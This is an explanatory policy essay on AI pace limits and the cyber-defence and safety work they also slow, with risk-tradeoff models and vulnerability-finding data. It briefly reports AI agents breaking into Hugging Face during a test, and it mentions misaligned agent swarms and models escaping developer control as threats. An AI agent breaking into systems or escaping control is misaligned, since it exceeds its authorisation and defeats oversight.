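# Pace limits on AI and the defensive and safety work they also slow

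## What a pace limit is and why it also slows defence

A pace limit is a rule that caps how fast AI systems may act, or how fast AI capabilities may advance. The idea has circulated since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. It became central to AI policy in 2026, as companies began to use AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction) to help build the next generation of AI. Supporters want people to have enough time to understand and correct what AI systems do. But people also use AI to stop cyberattacks, respond to epidemics and make AI systems safer, and a general limit on AI slows that work too.

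Suppose a law requires a person to approve every action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. The law would hold agents to human working pace, the speed at which people can do, follow or approve the work themselves. It would also be a uniform limit, one that applies equally to every use, but its effects would differ a good deal from one agent to another.

A criminal uses an agent to break into company networks. He runs it on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone can run it without the developer's controls. Nobody approves the agent's actions, and it works as fast as before. The law would slow him only if he rented a model from a company that had built the approval step into its service. A limit's reach is the share of harmful activity it slows, which here depends on how many attackers use services that comply.

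Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to monitor its network. The agent detects an intruder and proposes 120 containment steps, such as disconnecting servers, cancelling passwords and blocking addresses. If the on-call engineer needs two minutes to read and approve each step, containment takes four hours. Without the approvals, it might take a few minutes.

A university group researches alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do. The group wants an agent to run 500 small experiments over a weekend, but a person must approve each one. At one minute per approval, approving them all would take someone more than eight hours. If nobody comes in, none of the experiments run until Monday.

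The law still does some good in the hospital and the university. The hospital's agent could mistake a nightly backup for an attack and disconnect the wrong servers. A research agent can stray far outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. A person who reads each request would catch some of these errors, but the reviews would take the hours described above.

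### Limits on action, on development and on access

Limits on action include approval rules, compulsory delays before an agent acts, and caps on the number of actions per hour. They apply to systems that people already use, so they slow protective work from the first day, but by different amounts. Approval rules add time in proportion to the number of actions. A fixed ten-minute delay adds ten minutes even if the agent then does a hundred things at once. An hourly cap has no effect until the agent reaches it, which for a network defender is most likely during an attack.

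Limits on development slow the creation of more capable models. They include training pauses, caps on the share of computing power that a company may spend on capability research (work that makes AI systems able to do more), and waiting periods before a company may use a new model to help build its successor. A training pause doesn't change how the hospital's current agent works. It delays a better one, which weakens the hospital's position only if attackers' models keep improving in the meantime. These limits can either slow or speed up alignment research. A pause keeps newer models from alignment researchers, but a company that caps capability research may also give them the computing power and staff that the cap frees.

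Limits on access restrict who can use a model that already exists. A developer may delay a release or train the model to refuse certain requests, and a government may order the restriction. These limits don't set a pace, but they delay the spread of a capability, so defenders still have to wait, as they would under a pace limit. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Refusals are especially awkward for defenders because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. The usual remedy is vetted access, under which the provider gives a restricted model or feature only to users whose identity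 and purpose it has checked.

Vetted access is one form of defensive exemption, a provision that lets protective or safety work run faster than the limit allows.

Many AI safety measures are not pace limits. For example, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends, among other measures, that developers promptly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and that they protect critical software from theft. Both require money and staff time, but neither caps how fast any work can go.

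### Reasons for a limit

People notice mistakes late. If an agent taking 1,000 actions an hour goes wrong and its operator notices after half an hour, there are 500 actions to undo. At 20 actions an hour, there are ten. Requiring approval in advance can prevent even those, if the approver reads each request, which becomes less likely as requests pile up. More capable agents can do more damage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry, and others in the field may well think it less likely.

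The main argument for limiting the pace of AI development is that models may change faster than anyone can examine them. This could happen if AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. There is some evidence that the process has begun. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Testing has not kept up. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

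Laws, public debate and institutions also change only as fast as people can change them, so slower frontier AI development would give them more time to adapt. Voluntary restraint tends to be short-lived because every company fears that a rival will overtake it, so many supporters want a limit that binds all the leading developers at once.

Slowing down has drawbacks even where it works as intended. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take the risks of automated AI research seriously. But in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they also say that slower progress could postpone benefits such as new cures and abundant robotic labour. They favour preparing now so that a slowdown is possible, through policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown.

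### The July letter and Amodei's proposals

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of a few sentences. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the request is to prepare mechanisms for later use, which let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it is time to slow down.

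They do disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that the tools will not become sprawling. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, finds the wording too mild for the danger. Signatories made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone, according to a launch-day count that Mowshowitz reproduced.

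The signatories have in mind a limit on development. They list security measures and stronger oversight among the things the extra time would be used for. The letter has no provision for AI used in defence or safety research, which is perhaps to be expected, since it specifies no limit.

Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would require government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In those global talks he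 would also raise a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. He ruled out a halt. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. These steps limit development, and they also affect access somewhat, since more testing can delay release.

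Amodei wants a slowdown to allow more time for safety work. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks present models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would also use the time for more careful operations, testing and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model).

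That argument depends on safety work keeping its speed while capability research slows. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away and adequate safeguards need 18 months. If only capability research slows to half speed, the capability arrives after 24 months and the safeguards are ready in time. If a uniform limit halves the speed of both, the capability still arrives after 24 months, but the safeguards take 36. Legislatures and the public would gain a year, but the safeguards would still come after the capability.

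In November, Amodei addressed defence more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI systems, if pointed in the right direction, will probably be "among our best tools" for defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse on purpose. He again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds that a company could pass only with matching gains in safety. The speed limit would be a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new frontier model to improve its successors.

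Anthropic voluntarily began with a 14-day period in which it does not use a new model for research that would make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it at once, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and moved staff from capability work to security and alignment. It reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its own models. So a company can limit development and do more defensive work, if it chooses to spend the time that way. The 18,000 figure is Anthropic's own and does not show how many of the issues were serious.

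*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express critical of the "speed limit", points out that the arms-control treaties Amodei takes as a model capped missiles, which satellites can count. It adds that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of improvement because it is a number of days, but someone still has to be inside the company to see what the model is doing during the wait.

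### What is in force in December 2026

No law in force appears to cap the actions of AI systems at human working pace. The closest are the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises them as requiring developers to test their models and publish the results and a safety framework. A developer can meet these requirements while its agents act at any speed. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, lead sponsors of state frontier AI laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" themselves, which suggests that the sponsors' own statutes do not contain one.

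At the start of December, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright were still proposals, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's 14 days are voluntary, and Amodei calls such steps experiments. Many products and workplaces have approval steps for agents, but the operator chooses them and can usually switch them off. The restrictions that governments brought about in 2026, on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, were limits on access.

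### Risk-risk tradeoffs

Health and environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI. The standard work on it is John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), which examines risk-risk tradeoffs, where a measure that lowers one risk raises another. In their terms, the risk the measure is meant to lower is the "target risk" and the risk it raises is the "countervailing risk". One of their examples is chlorine, which kills disease-spreading microbes in drinking water but also forms by-products that may cause cancer.

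They sort such tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. Each of the four combinations has a name. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Type | Countervailing risk | Example with a pace limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same type, same people | A hospital requires approval for each action of its security agent, so that a faulty agent cannot shut down its systems. An intruder then shuts down the same systems while the agent waits. |
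| Risk substitution | Different type, same people | A worldwide training pause lowers everyone's risk from uncontrolled AI, and everyone waits longer for new medicines. |
| Risk transfer | Same type, different people | A developer gives a model that finds software flaws only to vetted large firms. They repair their systems, and attackers turn to small utilities that have no access. |
| Risk transformation | Different type, different people | An automated laboratory slows its agents to protect its staff from fires and toxic spills. Patients abroad wait longer for the treatment that the laboratory is developing. |

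The boundaries between these types depend on how broadly one describes a risk. If we call the harm in the training-pause example simply "early death", the substitution becomes an offset, and the comparison looks easier than it is. One limit can also produce several types at once. For example, slower security agents expose both the hospital and other clinics that share its network.

Graham and Wiener thought that countervailing risks go unnoticed partly because the people who bear them have no voice when the decision is made, as with a patient who will need a medicine that nobody has yet developed. They advised regulators to look for "risk-superior" moves, which lower the target risk and the countervailing risk together, rather than leave risks alone. Anthropic's wait, with its exception for safety and security staff, is an attempt at such a move, though 14 days in a single company is too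 little to tell whether it lowers either risk.

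## How to compare the risk a limit removes with the risk it adds

Graham and Wiener's four types show what kind of tradeoff a limit creates, but not whether the limit is worth having. Judging that requires estimating the risk the limit removes and the risk it adds in the same unit, such as dollars or lives per year. This takes five steps.

1. Name the target risk, narrowly enough that one could count it. "Harm from AI" is too broad. "Damage by AI agents that act faster than their operators can correct them" will do.
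2. List the countervailing risks. If a person must approve each action of an agent, the most obvious one is that intruders stay longer in computer networks.
3. Estimate the limit's reach, as a share of the harmful activity.
4. Estimate the delay to defence, in extra hours to contain an attack or extra months before a better vaccine or security tool arrives.
5. Add up the expected yearly loss with the limit and without it.

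### A worked example

For cyber defence, a short formula covers the main quantities:

Yearly loss = (attacks × hours to contain each one × loss per hour) + harm done by fast AI systems themselves

The figures in this example are all assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A country suffers 100 serious cyberattacks a year. In 60 of them, the attackers run their own models and would ignore any limit. In the other 40, they rent AI services that would comply. Defenders use AI agents that contain an attack in one hour, and each hour before containment costs the victim $50,000. AI agents also cause 20 accidents a year, each costing $1m.

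The government then requires a person to approve every action of every agent. Attacks that depend on rented services fall from 40 to 10, and accidents fall from 20 to 5. But the defenders' agents also wait for approval, so containment now takes nine hours.

| Assumed case | Attacks | Hours to contain | Loss from attacks | Loss from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 1 | $5m | $20m | $25m |
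| Uniform limit, some attackers ignore it | 70 | 9 | $31.5m | $5m | $36.5m |
| Uniform limit, all attackers slowed | 25 | 9 | $11.25m | $5m | $16.25m |

The limit prevents 15 accidents and 30 attacks, but the country is still $11.5m a year worse off because each of the remaining 70 attacks lasts nine times as long. If the limit reached every attacker and cut all attacks by the same three quarters, the country would lose $16.25m a year, compared with $25m without a limit.

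The break-even points are more useful than the totals, because a reader who doubts the assumptions can ask which break-even points the real figures are likely to cross. With 70 attacks a year, each hour of containment costs $3.5m. Accidents account for $5m of the original $25m, which leaves $20m for containment. The limit therefore pays for itself if defenders can contain an attack in less than about 5.7 hours with a person approving each step. If containment takes nine hours, the limit has to reach about 74% of attacks, rather than 40%, to break even. At nine hours and 40%, it breaks even once an average accident costs about $1.8m.

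### Estimating reach

A legal limit can work much better against some kinds of harm than others. Accidents mostly happen to companies and hospitals that obey the law, so a limit can slow nearly all the agents that cause them. Attackers are already breaking the law, so a limit may do little to slow theirs. A single overall figure for compliance would hide this difference.

The share of attackers who use compliant services today is also an upper estimate of the share a limit would affect, because some will switch. If half of the 40 move to open-weight models, the limit affects 20 attacks and cuts them to 5. That leaves 85 attacks a year, and the total rises to $43.25m. How many would switch depends on how much worse the uncontrolled models are, which changes every few months. Limits on development have the same problem with rival developers in countries that don't take part.

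The formula also simplifies the harm by assigning the same loss to each hour before containment. If a thief needs six hours to copy a database, containing him within one hour saves most of it and containing him after nine saves nothing. The formula also uses averages, which leave out rare disasters unless someone adds them. Suppose there is a further 1-in-1,000 chance each year that fast agents cause a disaster costing $20bn. That adds $20m to the expected loss without a limit. If the limit cuts the chance by three quarters, as it does with accidents, it adds only $5m to the expected loss with one. The totals become $45m without the limit and $41.5m with it, so the limit now gives the lower expected loss. Nobody can measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that has never happened, so two careful people can run the same calculation and disagree about the law. The expected loss with the limit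 also needs a similar term, for the chance that an attack becomes a national disaster because containment took nine hours.

### When attackers and defenders both slow down

A limit that slows attackers and defenders equally generally still changes the balance between them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how that balance shifts as both sides invest more. One of its models covers zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't.

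Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random, in proportion to their effort. If each finds *x* flaws, the attacker can expect *x* × (10 − *x*) / 10 zero days, which are flaws the defender missed. That is 0.9 if each side finds one flaw and 2.5 if each finds five. It drops to 1.6 if each finds eight, because the defender has repaired most of what the attacker finds, and to zero if each finds all ten. So more investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line that a larger one would fill.

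The effect of a limit depends on how many flaws each side can find when it begins. If both can find eight of the ten flaws and a limit halves the number each finds, the attacker's expected zero days rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If both start at four, the same limit lowers them from 2.4 to 1.6. A limit that binds only the defender helps the attacker in either case, raising expected zero days from 1.6 to 4.8 if both start at eight and from 2.4 to 3.2 if both start at four.

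It isn't clear where attackers and defenders stand now. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding was ambiguous. More effort would favour attackers at first, but automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Judging by the 18,000 issues that Anthropic reports fixing in its own systems, defenders have since become much more productive. But the model depends on the share of flaws that defenders find, and 18,000 could be nearly all of them or a small part.

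The pattern depends on the defender being able, in principle, to cover every point of attack, and on full cover at a point stopping the attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors miss and would get in each other's way if a ship tried to surround itself with them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, ten missiles against ten interceptors means two get through on average, and a hundred against a hundred means twenty. Holding both sides back therefore helps the defender at any level. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their results don't settle which pattern epidemics follow.

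A limit on development can also make the dangerous period last longer. Suppose each year's software has ten new flaws, and both sides' tools improve so that each side finds one in the first year, two in the second, and all ten in the tenth. Attackers get 16.5 zero days over the decade and none after that. If a limit halves the pace of improvement for both sides, each stage lasts two years and attackers get 33 before the defenders catch up. The worst year is no more dangerous than it would have been without the limit.

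### Risk per year and risk per new capability

Economists have debated the same reasoning as it applies to risks to civilisation as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. State risk comes from technology that already exists and accrues every year that people live with it; nuclear arsenals are the standard example. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as when an experiment might go catastrophically wrong the first time anyone runs it.

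With state risk, the danger at any level of technology is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there, so faster progress reduces it. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation passes through ten years with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, ten years at 1% and ten more at 0.1%, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of surviving is about 89%. At half the speed, it spends twenty years in each period, and the chance is about 79%. If progress stops for good in the middle period, the chance of surviving another century is about 37%, and it keeps falling after that.

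This depends on advanced technology eventually becoming safe. If it never does, catastrophe comes sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic because richer societies give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as they grow, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. They acknowledge that others doubt this. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert the idea of a temporary "time of perils" without strong defence, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the curve applies to an economy where humans are still in charge, and that a failure to coordinate could prevent it. Supporters of a pace limit on AI fear losing both human control and the ability to coordinate.

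With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on whether running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. The paper represents this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), and the risk per year grows with the speed of progress raised to that power. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. A slowdown then only postpones the danger, although stopping altogether would avoid the experiments that nobody has run yet. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total, so a limit that halves the speed also halves the total. If ζ is below 1, slowing down increases the total risk.

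Criminals who use published open-weight models and epidemics that start in nature are state risks, which continue during a training pause. The first model able to escape its developer's control would be a transition risk. The case for limiting AI development rests mostly on transition risks, and in particular on the idea that people can test and correct one new model at a time but not several at once. This amounts to assuming that ζ is above 1, which is plausible when people do the checking, but no one has measured ζ.

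In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The reason, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), is that transition risk can cap the safest rate, but any state risk keeps that rate above zero. This is an argument against a permanent halt, but not against slowing down from a rate that is already too high. Nobody knows whether the present rate is too high.

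The results about state risk also assume that all technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may well be better to support vaccines and discourage tools for engineering pathogens than to change the speed of everything. They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. In it, the world becomes more dangerous as technology advances, while safety improves over time at a rate that technology doesn't affect. If technology advances fast enough, the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. So for an AI limit, it matters how much safety work moves at a pace independent of AI, as legislation does, and how much depends on AI, which a uniform limit also slows.

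*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for weighing a state risk against a transition risk. Delaying the launch of a dangerous system is worthwhile as long as another year of waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the yearly background risk. Suppose the chance is 90% today and a year of work would raise it to 91.8%, a relative improvement of 2%. Waiting that year is worthwhile if the risk of some other catastrophe during it is below about 2%, and a mistake if it is higher. Binder was surprised how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could turn out to be rational.

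### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts ordinary death among the background risks. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans would extend this to about 1,400 if it went well. On life expectancy alone, launching it at once is better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above roughly 97%. When he allows for safety improving with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and months or a small number of years once the system exists. He argues that a pause improves safety most at that late stage because researchers can then test the actual system.

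These results are based only on the interests of people alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much longer delays, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as an argument for acceleration despite its disclaimers.

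The paper is more useful here for its list of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Bostrom offers these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some of the replies in the table come from critics, some come from Bostrom's own qualifications, and some follow from the events of 2026.

| How it could backfire | Reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people unwilling to pause again. | This might have happened in 2023. It is less likely now that models can do serious damage. |
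| Bad regulation adds paperwork and slows useful products without lowering the real risks. | This is a reason to write the rule well. |
| Development continues underground, or with less careful developers and states. | A pause that fails in this way doesn't show that speeding up is safer. |
| An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, with less oversight. | An international ban with inspections and no such exemption might avoid it. |
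| Nobody heeds the call, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings. | A failed call can still bring money for safety research, as a milder alternative. |
| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and sharpens rivalry between states. | Governments were competing over AI before anyone campaigned for a pause. |
| Parties to a treaty cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. | Inspectors could check that the largest data centres are idle. |
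| A pause brings recession and pessimism, and people fight over what there is. | Economies grew for a long time without advanced AI. |
| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers that better AI could reduce. | Better AI could also create more danger than it removes. |
| Enforcement needs a strong apparatus of control, which drifts towards totalitarianism. | States control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. |
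| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. | The pause could cover chips and algorithms too. |
| Some campaigners turn to extremism, and polarisation makes careful policy impossible. | Most contested policies carry this risk, and it depends on how people campaign. |
| AI companies and officials close ranks, play down the risk and sideline safety researchers. | Critics think this is happening anyway. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' letter on pacing. |
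| A short pause becomes permanent. | A limit can have an end date, as a 60-day or 90-day wait does. |

Some of the replies are weaker than they look. Extending a pause to chips and algorithms would prevent a sudden leap, but it would require policing far more people and equipment, which makes the worry about a control apparatus harder to dismiss. The comparison with nuclear material is also weak, because a stolen model is much easier to copy than uranium. Critics of Bostrom tend to describe several of his items as cases where the pause failed. They are right that this is no argument for going faster, but a legislature votes without knowing whether the pause will succeed, so the calculation has to include the chance of failure. If the law in the example has a 50% chance of reaching all attackers and otherwise reaches 40% of attacks, its expected loss is about $26.4m, slightly more than with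 no law. If the chance of full reach is 60%, the expected loss is about $24.4m, slightly less than with no law.

Several of Bostrom's items fit the five steps. Underground development and cheating reduce the limit's reach. Longer exposure to existing dangers is the same as the delay to defence. The reply that better AI might do more harm than good has to be judged tool by tool. A tool that writes software patches is easier to defend against that reply than a more capable general model, which will help whoever uses it. Recession, rivalry between states and political polarisation don't fit the steps. Nobody has a credible figure for them, so it's better to list them beside the total than to invent a number.

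Bostrom thinks the harm a pause does depends on who imposes it. A leading developer that pauses while it is ahead causes few problems, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, though its lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer and causes more problems. An international prohibition applies most widely, but it is the hardest to end because development couldn't continue anywhere else.

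### Counting the side benefits

*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) makes a well-known objection to comparing risks this way. It examines how American regulators and courts compared risks, and argues that the method is consistently biased against regulating because it searches for a regulation's side harms and systematically ignores its side benefits. Government reviewers and courts make the bias worse when they press agencies about side harms and nobody presses them about side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz propose "ancillary benefit analysis", in which officials look for good side effects as carefully as for bad ones.

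In the worked example, the law targets accidents with fast agents, so its effect on attackers, 30 fewer attacks a year, is strictly a side benefit. An analyst who followed the first two steps to the letter would count the accidents and the slower containment but leave out the 30 prevented attacks, and would put the total with the limit at $50m instead of $36.5m. The second step should therefore be to list both the other risks that the limit raises and those that it lowers.

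A limit also has the side benefit of giving defenders time to prepare. While it holds back a new capability, they can repair software, rehearse, and agree in advance which containment steps they can take without discussion. Suppose this work stops a fifth of the remaining 70 attacks and shortens containment from nine hours to seven. Together, these modest improvements reverse the result, because the total falls from $36.5m to $24.6m, just under the $25m without a limit.

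Whether defenders get this time depends on the kind of limit. An approval rule for agents gives them little, because it doesn't slow attackers who ignore it and it takes up the defenders' own staff with approvals. A delay before a new model's general release can give them a lot, if defenders have the model in the meantime and attackers don't have one as good. A training pause is somewhere in between, because it helps defenders who have a backlog of known flaws to repair but does less for those who were waiting for a better model to find the flaws. The time helps only if defenders use it, and a hospital with no money for security staff may be no better prepared after six months.

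People who want a limit can be biased too, because they tend to count the time it gains and forget the tools it delays. The July letter, which lists safety work that the extra time would allow, is open to that criticism. A fair comparison also counts each benefit only once. If the estimate of 15 fewer accidents already assumes that companies use a slowdown to improve their agents, the comparison shouldn't count that improvement again as preparation.

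## What a limit costs in cyber defence

Defending a computer network takes six kinds of work. Before an attack, people find flaws in software, write fixes and install them. Once an intruder is inside, they have to detect and contain him and investigate what he did. AI now helps with all six, but at some steps a person soon has to check its output, so faster AI helps little there. A pace limit harms defence most where AI could otherwise finish without waiting for anyone, and where the attacker leaves defenders little time.

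### Finding flaws

AI has sped up the search for flaws more than any other step in cyber defence. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in its products in 2026 by mid-November, nearly 1,100 of them in one monthly release. In 2025 Microsoft averaged around 100 fixes a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

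Speed matters most when an attacker is after the same flaw. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about and were about to use. SQLite's developers fixed it first, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*. It may be becoming common for two parties to find the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant machines, have seen several cases in which an AI tool finds a bug and another researcher then finds it independently, Hackaday reports. They now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected this kind of overlap to favour defenders, but a limit that slowed only the defenders' search would let attackers get to some flaws first.

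### Writing fixes

AI can also write the fix, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that ran without human help and searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the final.

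DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). They submitted a fix in 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and fixed 25%. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote fixes for 11. All 11 were in Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems fixed none of the six real flaws they found in C, an older language in which much of the internet's basic software is written. The presentation gives lower percentages for the planted flaws because DARPA first counted 70 of them and later corrected the number.

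DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be as small as assessing one bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they fixed. That figure includes money spent on failed attempts and on work that several teams duplicated.

An approval rule could have made the contest impossible or hardly affected it, depending on what the law counts as an action. The systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models. Approving every query, at one second each, would have taken one person 22 days without a break. If the rule covered only finished fixes, approving all 54 at half an hour each would have taken 27 hours.

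A contest fix has to pass the organisers' tests, but a fix to real software also has to satisfy the program's maintainers, which takes much longer than 45 minutes.

### Where the findings pile up

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. It began with about 50 organisations and added about 150 in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes what happens to the findings. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

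| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The models produced a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed the flaw | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. That leaves about 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or sent to maintainers. Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step", and the numbers support this, because the models could have worked at about a quarter of their speed and still produced as many candidates as people handled.

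Reviewers start with the flaws that look most serious, however, and slower models would have given them fewer to choose from. One serious flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and so run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Slower models might have found it months later, or after an attacker did.

Reports then wait for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes them checking both real reports and convincing false ones in their spare time. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic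 tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, but flaws that attackers are already using are exempt. The policy is a small voluntary pace limit with a defensive exemption, meant to keep maintainers from being overwhelmed.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, but only 15 more fixes. Timing explains some of the shortfall, since projects usually get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and more than 60% of the entries are less than 90 days old. But fixes for the older reports should have been arriving by then.

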